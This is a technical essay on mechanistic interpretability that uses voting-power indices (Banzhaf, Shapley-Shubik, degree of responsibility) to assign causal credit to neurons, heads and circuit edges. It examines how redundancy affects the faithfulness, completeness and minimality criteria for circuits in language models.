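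Two disjoint flipping sets are evidence against the original answer being overdetermined. If either of two separate groups can overturn the answer, every sufficient set must include at least one member of each. Under unanimity, for example, each voter is a flipping set and there is no surplus. The *new* answer, however, was overdetermined once all 12 neurons had their copied activations, because either group alone would have put the bridge ahead.

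This also helps explain a pattern Yavuz found after looking at the data. Among the flipped cases with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 had disjoint flipping sets, compared with 4 of 13 with larger margins. A few neurons can overturn a small lead, so twelve neurons can include several separate groups that each do so. When the smallest flipping set has seven members, as in Gemma's *Lion King* case, twelve neurons cannot include two disjoint ones. The exact proportions mean little, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and the small and large margins came from different questions.

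The effect of a subset of neurons was roughly proportional to the sum of its members' separate effects, and this accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the variation between subsets. But the combined effect was only about four fifths of that sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs across the three models interacted by more than the study's threshold. Many smaller interactions could still produce the shortfall, and the runs were not numerically precise enough to detect them. A weighted vote is therefore a fair approximation here, but someone who predicts a flip by adding up single-neuron effects will often choose too small a group.

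### A group with nothing to say about the question

In a separate experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose which of two cities was a country's capital. He selected 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. By the usual standards, this was good evidence that the group helped to choose the right capital.

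He then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin did not change. The activations were nearly the same whatever the question was, typically deviating from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, and he found no evidence that this signal carried information specific to Paris.

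The same twelve neurons therefore support the answer if absent neurons are set to zero, but make no difference if absent neurons take their values from another prompt. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Zeroing tests whether the model needs these neurons to answer with its usual confidence. Resampling tests whether they help explain why it answered "Paris" here rather than "Stockholm", so only resampling bears on what actually caused that choice. Comparing these neurons with random ones does not distinguish between the two questions.

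Yavuz describes his results as pilot-scale, with at most 11 two-step questions per model and interventions only at the last token of the prompt. His selection method is a more serious limitation for the study of voting. It favours neurons with strong individual effects, so the small flipping sets do not show that the answers rested on few neurons in total. In the running example, an exhaustive search over all 4,096 subsets of twelve components would also find none that changes the answer when zeroed, because the twelve together contribute 0.6 nats to an answer that leads by 2.

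## Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices as credit for neurons and heads

A power index measures how often a component is pivotal across a range of hypothetical coalitions, whereas the degree of responsibility depends only on the nearest coalition in which the component is pivotal. Game theorists use these indices to work out how much influence a voting rule gives each voter, which can differ greatly from the voter's share of the votes.

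### Two ways of counting pivotal votes

Suppose that $n$ voters make up a set $N$, and that $v(S)$ is 1 if the coalition $S$ wins and 0 if it loses. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition equal weight. It is the fraction of coalitions of the *other* voters that lose without voter $i$ and win with $i$:

$$B_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley-Shubik index gives every order of joining equal weight. Voters join one at a time, and the pivotal voter is the one whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The index is the fraction of the $n!$ possible orders in which that voter is $i$:

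$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction inside the sum is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Each order has one pivotal voter, so the Shapley-Shubik indices always add up to 1, but the Banzhaf indices may not. Both formulas also work when $v(S)$ is some other number, such as a network's accuracy. In this general form, the Shapley-Shubik index is called the Shapley value.

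Suppose three voters, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes and the quota is 51, which game theorists write as [51; 50, 49, 1]. A can reach the quota with either B or C, while B and C together have only 50 votes. The voters can join in six orders. A is pivotal in the four where A does not come first. In the other two, the second voter is pivotal, B once and C once. The Shapley-Shubik indices are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

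A's Banzhaf index is 3/4 because adding A produces a win in three of the four possible cases: B alone, C alone, and B and C together, but not when both are absent. B is pivotal only when A is in and C is out, and C only when A is in and B is out, so each has an index of 1/4. Under both indices, the voter with 49 votes has the same power as the voter with one. Similarly, a neuron that contributes 49 times as much to the margin as another may matter no more to whether the answer wins.

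### Three scores for the same component

In the running example, a component is pivotal when exactly 160 of the other 199 have joined. Its Banzhaf index is

$$\frac{\binom{199}{160}}{2^{199}}\approx5\times10^{-19}.$$

Its Shapley-Shubik index is 1/200, because 200 interchangeable components share a total of 1. Its degree of responsibility is 1/40. All three scores are for the same component, network and prompt.

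A formula from Owen (1972), which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) includes in its survey, makes the gap between the two indices easier to understand. In this formula, each of the other components joins the coalition independently with probability $p$. The Banzhaf index is the chance that component $i$ is pivotal when $p$ is one half, and the Shapley-Shubik index is the average of that chance over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1.

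At $p=0.5$, about 100 of the other 199 components join, with a standard deviation of 7, so 160 is more than eight standard deviations above the mean. The chance of exactly 160 joining is about 7 percent at $p=0.8$ and falls steeply on either side, to 2 in 100,000 at $p=0.9$. The average over all values of $p$ is 1/200. The Banzhaf figure is tiny because it describes a network missing half of its supporting components, which almost never comes close to giving the answer.

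These calculations fix the opposition at 8 nats and vary only which supporters are present. If the opposition instead consists of a thousand components of 0.008 nats each, which also join with probability one half, about half of each side tends to be absent. The two sides are then much more evenly matched, and a supporter's Banzhaf index rises to about 0.0015. This increase of fifteen orders of magnitude comes entirely from the analyst's decision about which components count as players.

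### Power before the vote and credit after it

In politics, a power index usually describes a voting rule before anyone has voted, but credit for an outcome depends on how people voted. Suppose that five voters have weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, and the quota is 51. Each voter with 15 votes has a Banzhaf index of 3/16. If one of them and the two heaviest voters support a proposal and the other two oppose it, the proposal passes. This voter has power under the rule but gets no causal credit for the outcome, because adding 15 votes never turns a losing group of the other supporters into a winning one. Both 35 + 15 and 20 + 15 fall short, and 35 + 20 is already enough.

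*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) turns a power index into a measure of credit after the event. It starts from the NESS test and, for each action, counts the groups of actual actions that are sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without that action. Dividing this count by the total for all actions gives the action's degree of causation. The result is the Banzhaf index, calculated on the actions that people actually took and normalized so that the shares add up to 1. Each component in the running example gets 1/200.

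A group counts here even if some of its other members are superfluous. Lawyers usually restrict the NESS test to minimal sufficient sets, but Braham and van Hees show that counting only those gives odd results. In their example, a proposal passes if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five support it. Voter 1 belongs to one minimal sufficient set, which has no other members, while each of the others belongs to three. Voter 1 would therefore get a share of 1/13, and each of the others 3/13, even though only voter 1 could have passed the proposal alone. If all sufficient sets are counted, voter 1 is necessary in eleven and each of the others in three, so the shares become 11/23 and 3/23. Restricting the test to minimal sets doesn't change whether a component counts as a cause, but it can reverse the ranking of components by how much they contributed.

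Braham had earlier worked on the same problem with Manfred Holler. According to Wikisum's *Braham and Holler*, a set of student notes on their 2006 paper, they used the NESS test to establish that a member of a collective contributed to an outcome, and then to rank and measure the contributions. Holler's own power index counts minimal winning coalitions, and he later proposed using it to allocate responsibility. Braham and van Hees reject it for this purpose because of cases like the five-voter committee.

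Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) argues that it does, while acknowledging that most current theories treat it as all or nothing. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) counts Braham and van Hees among those who think it comes in degrees. Braham and van Hees's position is more cautious than this suggests, since each test has a yes-or-no result and only the number of yes results varies. A sceptic could also point to the running example, where several reasonable ways of counting give very different degrees.

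### Shares of credit and absolute credit

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, replied to a draft of *Degrees of Causation*. They accept the NESS test but object to dividing a fixed total. If three people all vote yes, each gets a share of 1/3 under either unanimity or simple majority rule, even though each could have blocked the proposal only under unanimity. Felsenthal and Machover prefer an absolute measure, the sociologist James Coleman's "power to prevent action", which is the fraction of winning coalitions in which a voter is critical. Each of the three voters scores 1 under unanimity and 1/2 under majority rule.

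They also argue that coalitions should include only people who voted yes. If coalitions can include opponents, a supporter whose vote was unnecessary can score higher than one whose vote was essential, as in one of their examples, where the scores are 9/17 and 5/17. For a network, this means varying only the components that supported the answer and holding the opposing components at their actual strength. The Banzhaf index of $5\times10^{-19}$ meets this requirement, but the value of 0.0015 does not.

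Coleman's measure gives a component in the running example a score of about 0.61 because it considers only winning coalitions. When components join by coin flips, about three quarters of winning coalitions have exactly 161 members, the minimum needed to win, so every member of those is critical. The answer won with 39 supporters to spare, so a score of 0.61 greatly overstates how close each component came to being needed.

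A voter's normalized share can also fall when the voter gains votes. In one example, seven shareholders hold 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, the quota is 11, and all vote yes. The largest shareholder has a normalized share of 11/23, or 47.8 percent. If this shareholder buys one of the single votes and casts it the same way, the share falls to 17/36, or 47.2 percent. On the absolute measure, the largest shareholder scores 1 before and after the purchase. Felsenthal and Machover point out that a polluter could similarly reduce its share of a fine by taking over a smaller polluter and dumping both firms' toxins.

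Braham and van Hees deal with takeovers by dividing credit among actions before adding it up for each agent. In one example, one firm dumps 2 litres of a toxin, another dumps half a litre, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. They treat each half-litre as a separate player, which makes five identical players, so the firms get 4/5 and 1/5 of the credit.

These shares, however, are exactly proportional to the amounts dumped, and they would be the same whether the lethal dose were half a litre or 2 litres, because the voting rule doesn't affect the result once the players are equal units. In an earlier example, one component contributed 9 nats and twenty contributed 0.05 each, against an opposition of 8. This method splits the large component into 180 units and gives it 90 percent of the credit, while each small component gets 0.5 percent. If the players are whole components instead, the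 large one gets all the credit. The choice between these results depends on whether it makes sense to imagine the large component in this network as partly active, which can't be determined from the index.

### Databases as an exact test

Comparing these measures on a real network is difficult, because every coalition requires another run with some components disabled. Database researchers have compared them in a cleaner setting. A database is a set of facts, and a query is true or false of any subset of them, so each fact can be treated as a voter. The setting is cleaner because removing facts still leaves an ordinary database, whereas a network with most of its heads disabled barely functions as a network.

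*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) gives the simplest example of the two indices disagreeing with degree of responsibility. A query is true if fact $e_0$ is present, or if $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both present, and in the example all three facts are present. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because removing $e_1$ makes $e_0$ pivotal, and removing $e_0$ makes $e_1$ and $e_2$ pivotal. Both indices rank $e_0$ first, since it can make the query true alone while $e_1$ and $e_2$ need each other. For $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$, the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

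These are the same numbers as in the weighted vote, so neither index can distinguish the two cases. But the voter with 50 votes was necessary for a win and could not win alone, while $e_0$ is sufficient and not necessary. The degree of responsibility can distinguish them, since the voter with 50 votes has a degree of 1 if everyone votes yes. A high index shows that a component matters, but not whether removing it would change the output or whether restoring it alone would bring the output back.

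In a second example from Bienvenu and colleagues, the indices again distinguish facts with equal responsibility. The minimal sufficient sets are $\{e_5,e_6\}$, $\{e_7,e_8\}$ and $\{e_7,e_9\}$. Facts $e_5$ and $e_7$ both have responsibility 1/2, although $e_7$ has two possible partners and $e_5$ has one. The Shapley values are 1/5 for $e_5$ and 11/30 for $e_7$, and the Banzhaf values are 5/16 and 9/16.

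The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index give the same ranking in both examples, but they can differ. Suppose an output occurs if component $a$ is active with at least three of its six helpers, or if component $b$ is active with helper $x$ or with both $y$ and $z$. All eleven components are active. Both $a$ and $b$ have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley value is higher for $b$ (0.248 versus 0.237), while the Banzhaf index is higher for $a$ (0.451 versus 0.420). When half the helpers are present, $a$ is more likely than $b$ to have enough of them. When few are present, $b$ is more likely to have enough because it can work with $x$ alone, and the Shapley value gives these small coalitions more weight than the Banzhaf index does.

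Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *Causality-Based Scores Alignment in Explainable Data Management*, investigated when such disagreements can occur by comparing responsibility with a score called the causal effect. This score is the change in the probability that a query is true when one fact goes from absent to present, with every other fact present with probability one half. Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, had shown that it equals the Banzhaf index. Azúa and Bertossi found that whether the two scores always rank facts in the same order depends on the form of the query and, crucially, on whether there are background facts, which the analyst takes as given and never removes. In a network, the components that the experimenter leaves running are the same kind of background.

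Unrelated facts can also affect a ranking. Bienvenu and colleagues describe two facts whose order under the Shapley value depends on two other facts that appear in no minimal sufficient set with either of them. They attribute this to the fixed total of 1, which all relevant facts must share, and warn that non-specialists may find the scores hard to interpret.

### Shapley values inside networks

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Their components were filters, each of which looks for one visual pattern all over the image, and $v(S)$ was the network's accuracy with only the filters in $S$ working normally. They fixed the output of every other filter at its average. One of their networks, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, far too many to test every coalition, so they estimated the values by sampling:

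1. Put the filters in a random order, disable them one at a time, and record how much accuracy each step costs.
2. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and count the remaining filters as having contributed nothing in that order.
3. Repeat with new orders, but measure only filters that might still belong to the top 100, given the uncertainty in the estimates so far.

Stopping early and concentrating on the uncertain filters each made the calculation roughly ten times faster. The values were very uneven. Disabling the ten highest-valued filters reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and disabling the top twenty reduced it to 8 percent, while disabling twenty random filters had no effect.

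This is good evidence that the network's accuracy depended heavily on a few filters, but it is little evidence for or against voting. The scores are based on accuracy over many images, so a filter needed to classify most of them correctly will rank high even if each classification also rests on hundreds of weaker filters. The method also works poorly when components are equally strong. If 200 filters are tied, there is no top 100 to find, and most of the sampling goes into trying to separate them.

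Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used a related method, multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which disables many combinations of units and estimates each unit's average effect. One test compared small networks that recognized handwritten digits, each with a hidden layer of 200 neurons, trained with or without a penalty on large weights. In the networks trained with the penalty, disabling the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance, while disabling the other 160 did no harm. Without the penalty, the network still classified half the digits correctly after losing its top 40 neurons, and it did slightly worse after losing the other 160. Its computation was therefore spread across more neurons, and the low-scoring ones could together perform a good part of it.

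They also scored the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which each layer contains eight of these alternative sub-networks. Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy on simple tasks by 16 percent, while removing the other seven in that layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues then removed experts in order of their arithmetic scores and tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which it normally answered about 65 percent correctly. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14 percent, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert, and removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced it to zero. They suggest that the low-scoring experts may be redundant. Some could instead be irrelevant to arithmetic, and removing all 70 together does not distinguish these from the redundant ones.

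In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) applied Shapley values on a much smaller scale, within a single attention head. A head attends to positions whose keys match its query, and copies information from the values at those positions. The query, keys and values can each come from a clean or a corrupted prompt, which makes eight combinations, few enough to test them all. They measured how far the head's output pointed towards the right answer in each case and divided the total change among the query, keys and values.

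They applied this to sentences such as "After Mary and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The query received most of the credit in heads that copy the name into the output, while the keys received most of it in heads that direct the attention of later heads. This is useful for describing what each head depends on, but it doesn't address how to divide credit for the answer among the heads.

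All three studies used Shapley values. Rozemberczki and colleagues mention the Banzhaf index as a way of ranking a model's inputs, but it would be easy to estimate for components too. Researchers who disable components by coin flips and compare runs with and without a given head are already measuring that head's Banzhaf value, because it is equivalent to the causal effect. For small groups, both indices can be calculated exactly, and Yavuz's measurements of all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons are enough to do so within each group.

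### What it costs to find a pivotal component

With 200 components there are about $1.6\times10^{60}$ coalitions, so on a real network both indices require sampling. Sampling is impractical for the Banzhaf index of the running example, because an experimenter would expect to try about $2\times10^{18}$ random coalitions before finding one in which a given component was pivotal. Any feasible sample would give all 200 components a score of zero, as removing them one at a time does.

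Sampling random orders works better, because every order has a pivotal component. It takes about 20,000 orders to estimate a value of 1/200 to within about 10 percent. If adding a supporter never hurts, the experimenter can find the pivotal component in each order by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about eight runs. That makes roughly 160,000 runs of the network to learn that the components of one answer are equally important. (If contributions simply add up and the analyst already knows them, a computer can calculate both indices from a table, without running the network again.)

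Taking the margin as the outcome avoids this computation. Each component then adds 0.05 nats whichever others are present, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 0.05, and ablating it once is enough to find them. The indices add information beyond a single ablation only when components interact or the outcome has a threshold. But a threshold also weakens the usual argument for the Shapley value, which is that no other measure satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. One requirement is that a component's credit for the sum of two scores equals the sum of its credits for each. Ghorbani and Zou find this natural for accuracy on two sets of images. Bienvenu and colleagues call it nonsensical for true-or-false queries, because the sum of two true answers is not itself a true-or-false answer. Braham and van Hees reject it for individual events on similar grounds, since combining two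 situations creates a new causal structure.

### Coalitions that no prompt produces

In a random order, a component is equally likely to arrive at any position, so half the weight in the Shapley value goes to coalitions containing fewer than half the components. This is not a problem for a committee, which can still meet when few members attend. In the networks that Ghorbani and Zou tested, however, small coalitions left the model "dead", with accuracy near zero, so they could stop early in each order. The scores then come almost entirely from the first removals, while the network still works, even though the formula gives equal weight to every stage.

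A partly disabled network may be more misleading than a fully disabled one. For example, averages from ordinary text pushed Gao and Gao's model towards the wrong label. A component that is pivotal in such a state gets credit for an effect it never has on a real prompt. Even values from a closely matched prompt can create combinations that neither prompt would produce on its own.

Restricting the average to nearly intact networks would avoid these states. In the running example, it would also remove nearly all the credit, because no component becomes pivotal until 39 others are disabled. An experimenter who disables a random tenth of the components at a time would find a given component pivotal in about 2 of 100,000 trials. An index can give noticeable credit to the components behind a heavily overdetermined output only if it includes networks that differ a good deal from the one that produced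 the output.

### Credit when components are copied

Suppose the network has a second copy of each of the 200 components, with the opposition still at 8 nats. The margin rises from 2 to 12 nats, and the network must now lose 240 components before the answer changes. The last row of the table shows the absolute measure that Felsenthal and Machover propose.

| Measure | 200 components | 400 components |
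|---|---:|---:|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/40 | 1/240 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 1/200 | 1/400 |
| Banzhaf index | $5\times10^{-19}$ | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Critical coalitions ÷ winning coalitions | 0.61 | $8\times10^{-6}$ |

Each component is now much further from being needed, and three of the four scores fall. But the Banzhaf index rises more than ten-trillionfold, because the quota of 161 is closer to half of 400 than it was to half of 200. The absolute measure falls steeply because nearly every coalition now has more support than it needs to win. The Shapley-Shubik index is the only score that depends solely on the number of components, so it would also be 1/400 if the quota were 1 or 400.

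Copying can cause a researcher to overlook a mechanism that was originally concentrated in one component. A single component that is both necessary and sufficient scores 1 on all four measures. If the network has ten copies of it, and any one is enough, each copy has a degree of responsibility of 1/10, a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/10 and a Banzhaf index of 1/512. A researcher who keeps only components above some cutoff could discard all ten. The ten Shapley-Shubik indices still add up to 1, so a researcher who knows that the copies belong together can add them to recover the mechanism's importance. Adding the Banzhaf indices doesn't recover it, because they total only about 0.02.

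## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality when circuits have redundant parts

A researcher who proposes a circuit has to decide which components belong to it. Redundancy makes this difficult because an output with surplus support persists when many of the components that helped produce it are removed. Kevin Wang and colleagues faced this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They set three criteria for a circuit that later studies build on.

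### The three criteria

Let $M$ be the whole network and $C$ the circuit. Let $F(S)$ be the average margin of the right name over the wrong one when the components in $S$ run normally and the experimenter ablates the rest.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in $C$, some subset $K$ of the other members makes $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ large.

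Completeness means that the circuit and the network respond alike when the same components are removed from both. Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which do little until the heads that normally copy the name are removed. A circuit without the backups still gives the right name. But if an experimenter removes the name-copying heads from both the circuit and the network, only the network recovers.

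The minimality criterion is a contingency test like the one in the Halpern-Pearl definition, with $K$ as the contingency. A component passes if removing it makes a difference after some set of other components has been removed, even if removing it alone makes no difference. Backup heads can therefore pass, and so could the individually weak heads in Gao and Gao's 189-head circuit. Unlike the degree of responsibility, the criterion does not depend on how large $K$ has to be.

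### Which circuit the running example has

Suppose $F$ is 1 if the answer leads and 0 otherwise, and the criteria allow no discrepancy. The opposition of 8 nats stays active throughout. Let the circuit contain $c$ of the 200 contributors.

1. The circuit is faithful only if $c$ is at least 161.
2. Suppose $c$ is at least 161 but less than 200. Remove $c-160$ of the circuit's members from both the circuit and the network. The circuit now has 160 contributors, which only tie. The network has the same 160 plus the ones that the circuit omitted, so its answer still leads. The circuit is incomplete.
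3. If $c=200$, the circuit and the network have the same contributors after any removal, so the circuit is complete.
4. The full set also passes the minimality test. After any 39 removals, 161 contributors remain and each is pivotal.

Only the full set of 200 contributors meets all three criteria. A circuit of 161 is faithful but incomplete, because removing one member changes the circuit's answer but not the network's. A circuit that omits just one contributor is also incomplete, because removing 39 of its members leaves it with 160, one too few, while the network still has the 161 it needs.

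The same argument works for unequal votes if support is monotone. Suppose the circuit omits a component $v$ that belongs to a minimal sufficient set $S$. If we remove every circuit member outside $S$ from both the circuit and the network, the circuit keeps only part of $S$, which is not sufficient, while the network keeps all of it. A complete circuit must therefore include every member of every minimal sufficient set. Minimality excludes all other components, because they never make a difference. A complete and minimal circuit therefore contains exactly the components that pass the direct NESS test.

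This depends on treating the output as a yes-or-no event, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the margin. A circuit that omits one contributor has a margin that differs from the network's by 0.05 nats whichever $K$ the experimenter removes, so the completeness test gives no information beyond the faithfulness test. Every contributor's minimality score is also 0.05 nats. When the margin is measured, testing completeness is informative only if components interact, as backup heads do.

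### A weaker test of completeness

Nobody can try every $K$. If an experimenter chooses $K$ by flipping a coin for each of the 199 members of a nearly complete circuit, the chance of exposing the missing contributor is about $5\times10^{-19}$, the same as its Banzhaf index. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that later researchers worried about sampling too few subsets and turned to a simpler test, in which they remove the whole circuit from the network and check whether performance collapses.

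This requirement is much weaker. In the running example, any 40 contributors meet it. Any 161 meet it and also pass the faithfulness test, because the remaining 39 cannot produce the answer.

| Contributors in the circuit | Faithful | Answer falls when the circuit is removed | Complete by Wang's test | Every member matters alone | Every member matters after some removals |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
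| 40 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 161 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 199 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 200 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

(The last two columns describe removals from the circuit running on its own.)

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests of such criteria in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six circuits from the literature. Circuits that researchers had built into a model passed, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this and related work that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. A circuit can fail because it is wrong, but a correct circuit whose components vote also fails strict necessity tests, because no single component is necessary.

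### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers often look for the smallest faithful circuit, on the assumption that it is the easiest to interpret. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four versions of this goal:

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit is faithful and has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- In a *locally minimal* circuit, removing any one component does so.
- In a *subset-minimal* circuit, removing any group of components does so.
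- A *cardinally minimal* circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit in the network.

Circuits that meet the weaker versions of minimality take less computation to find. Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of tests that grows logarithmically with the network's size. Finding a locally minimal circuit by repeated passes can take a number of tests that grows quadratically.

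In the running example, all four definitions select the circuits with exactly 161 members. A circuit with 162 can lose any one member, so it is not even quasi-minimal. The full set of 200 fails all four definitions even though every member contributed.

The definitions come apart when votes are unequal. Take the earlier case of one component that contributes 1.5 nats and 170 that contribute 0.05 each, against an opposition of 8. The large component with 140 small ones is quasi-minimal, because the circuit can lose a small member but not the large one. A circuit of 161 small components is locally minimal, and also subset-minimal. The smallest faithful circuits have 132 members, the large component and any 131 small ones. (Under monotone support, local and subset-minimality always coincide, because further removals cannot repair a broken circuit.)

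When a network has redundant parts, the smallest faithful circuit therefore has a well-defined size but not a unique set of components. If the smallest circuit has 161 components, that count is a property of the network, but which 161 a researcher lists also depends on how they searched.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues try to recover what a search for small circuits leaves out. They treat the network as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another, and classify edges by how the receiving component combines its inputs. In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the response is the sum of the inputs.

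As in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy network, noising one input at a time misses OR gates because the other input keeps the receiver active. Denoising one input at a time misses AND gates because the other input is still corrupted. Both procedures detect ADDER inputs because each input changes the sum.

The search method also affects which redundant edges end up in the circuit. ACDC, a widely used greedy method, tests edges one at a time and permanently removes those with little effect. At an OR gate with two inputs, it removes the first input it tests and keeps the second, because the gate's output now depends on it. A gradient method estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact, so it misses both.

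Chen and colleagues therefore run both noising and denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tested the labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. This test is a useful consistency check but not independent evidence, because the labels come from similar interventions.

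The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges varied with the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each. Edge attribution patching, a gradient method, found far fewer OR edges. Edge Pruning, which uses optimization to learn which edges to keep, found mostly ADDER edges and few AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to the methods, since the last two favour edges with large individual effects. The proportions are therefore not a measure of how much redundancy the model contains. The OR edges into a receiver almost always came from components with the same known function, which is better evidence of redundancy.

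A 161-of-200 quota fits none of these gates. An ADDER followed by a threshold describes it more naturally than an OR over every possible AND of 161 contributors, which would have $5\times10^{41}$ terms.

If the outcome is whether the answer leads, the 200 identical contributors also get different labels, which depend only on the order of the search. Suppose a greedy noising search tests them in order from 1 to 200, discarding the first 39 and keeping the other 161. A greedy denoising search in the same order restores 160 before the answer depends on the next, so it keeps the last 40. The method would label 121 of the contributors AND, 40 ADDER and none OR, and it would miss 39. If the denoising search runs in the opposite order, the labels become 160 AND, 39 OR and one ADDER.

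### Two circuits that share 4 percent of their edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits for the same task. They mostly studied "sheaves", circuits that must work when all edges outside the circuit carry zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, Chen, Jin and colleagues found one sheaf with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, out of about 32,500. Both always preferred the right name. They shared 96 edges, 4.1 percent of all the edges in either. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other tests, the overlap was between 5 and 11 percent. The sheaves had many more heads and MLPs in common than edges, so they differ mainly in how those components connect.

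The paper concludes that both mechanisms are present and active in normal operation, but the results support only a weaker claim because, as with Oskin's small sets, setting everything else to zero also removes the components that push against the answer. In the running example, two circuits that each produce the answer while all the opposing components are active must overlap by at least 61 percent, but they can be disjoint when those components are set to zero.

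A second measurement is evidence against two independent mechanisms. With the first sheaf removed, the network chose the right name only 46.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's edges remained, along with thousands of others. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to the second sheaf, or the other edges overwhelm it. Either way, the second sheaf could not take over from the first within the full network.

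Changing only the replacement value had a large effect on how much the circuits from different runs overlapped. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC several times with the same cutoff, varying the order in which it tested heads. When they replaced the activations on removed edges with those from an altered prompt, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run appeared in all of them (29 percent). When they used zeros instead, 302 of 6,951 did (4 percent).

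The overlap between circuits also depended on which effect they had to preserve. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair overlapped by 34 percent when the circuits had to preserve the model's whole distribution over next words, but by only 6 percent when they had to get the task right. Again, describing the output in more detail leaves less room for surplus support.

### Is there a common core?

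Over twenty searches on the Mary-and-John task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one sheaf and only 11 in all of them. Twenty random edge sets the size of these sheaves would almost certainly share no edge, and small cores of this kind reached over 90 percent accuracy on their own, although Chen, Jin and colleagues take the result as evidence against a common core. A path of just three edges, from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7 percent on its own.

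That head's role is surprising because Wang and colleagues had classed it as a "negative name mover", a head that lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The three-edge circuit supplies nothing to direct the head's attention, so the head may lower every name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, which would leave "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit gets the answer by a mechanism that the intact network does not rely on.

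Removing any one of the three edges from the full network left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. This looks like a quota of two out of three, which would give each edge a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The pattern is odd for edges that follow one another on a single path, because removing one should break the path. Searches that excluded all three edges failed on the task as a whole but succeeded when the researchers treated sentences with different name orders as separate tasks.

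Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why such alternatives exist. It assumes that

- edges make additive contributions to the logits, with no normalization,
- each contribution stays approximately the same whichever other edges are present,
- the model's answer leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt,
- reducing the network to either circuit changes no logit by more than $\delta$, where $\delta<\gamma/2$, and
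- two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly equal total contributions.

The two circuits then give the same answers as the full model, much as different coalitions can reach the same result in a vote with a comfortable lead. But the fourth assumption already makes both circuits faithful, so the theorem does not prove that faithful alternatives exist.

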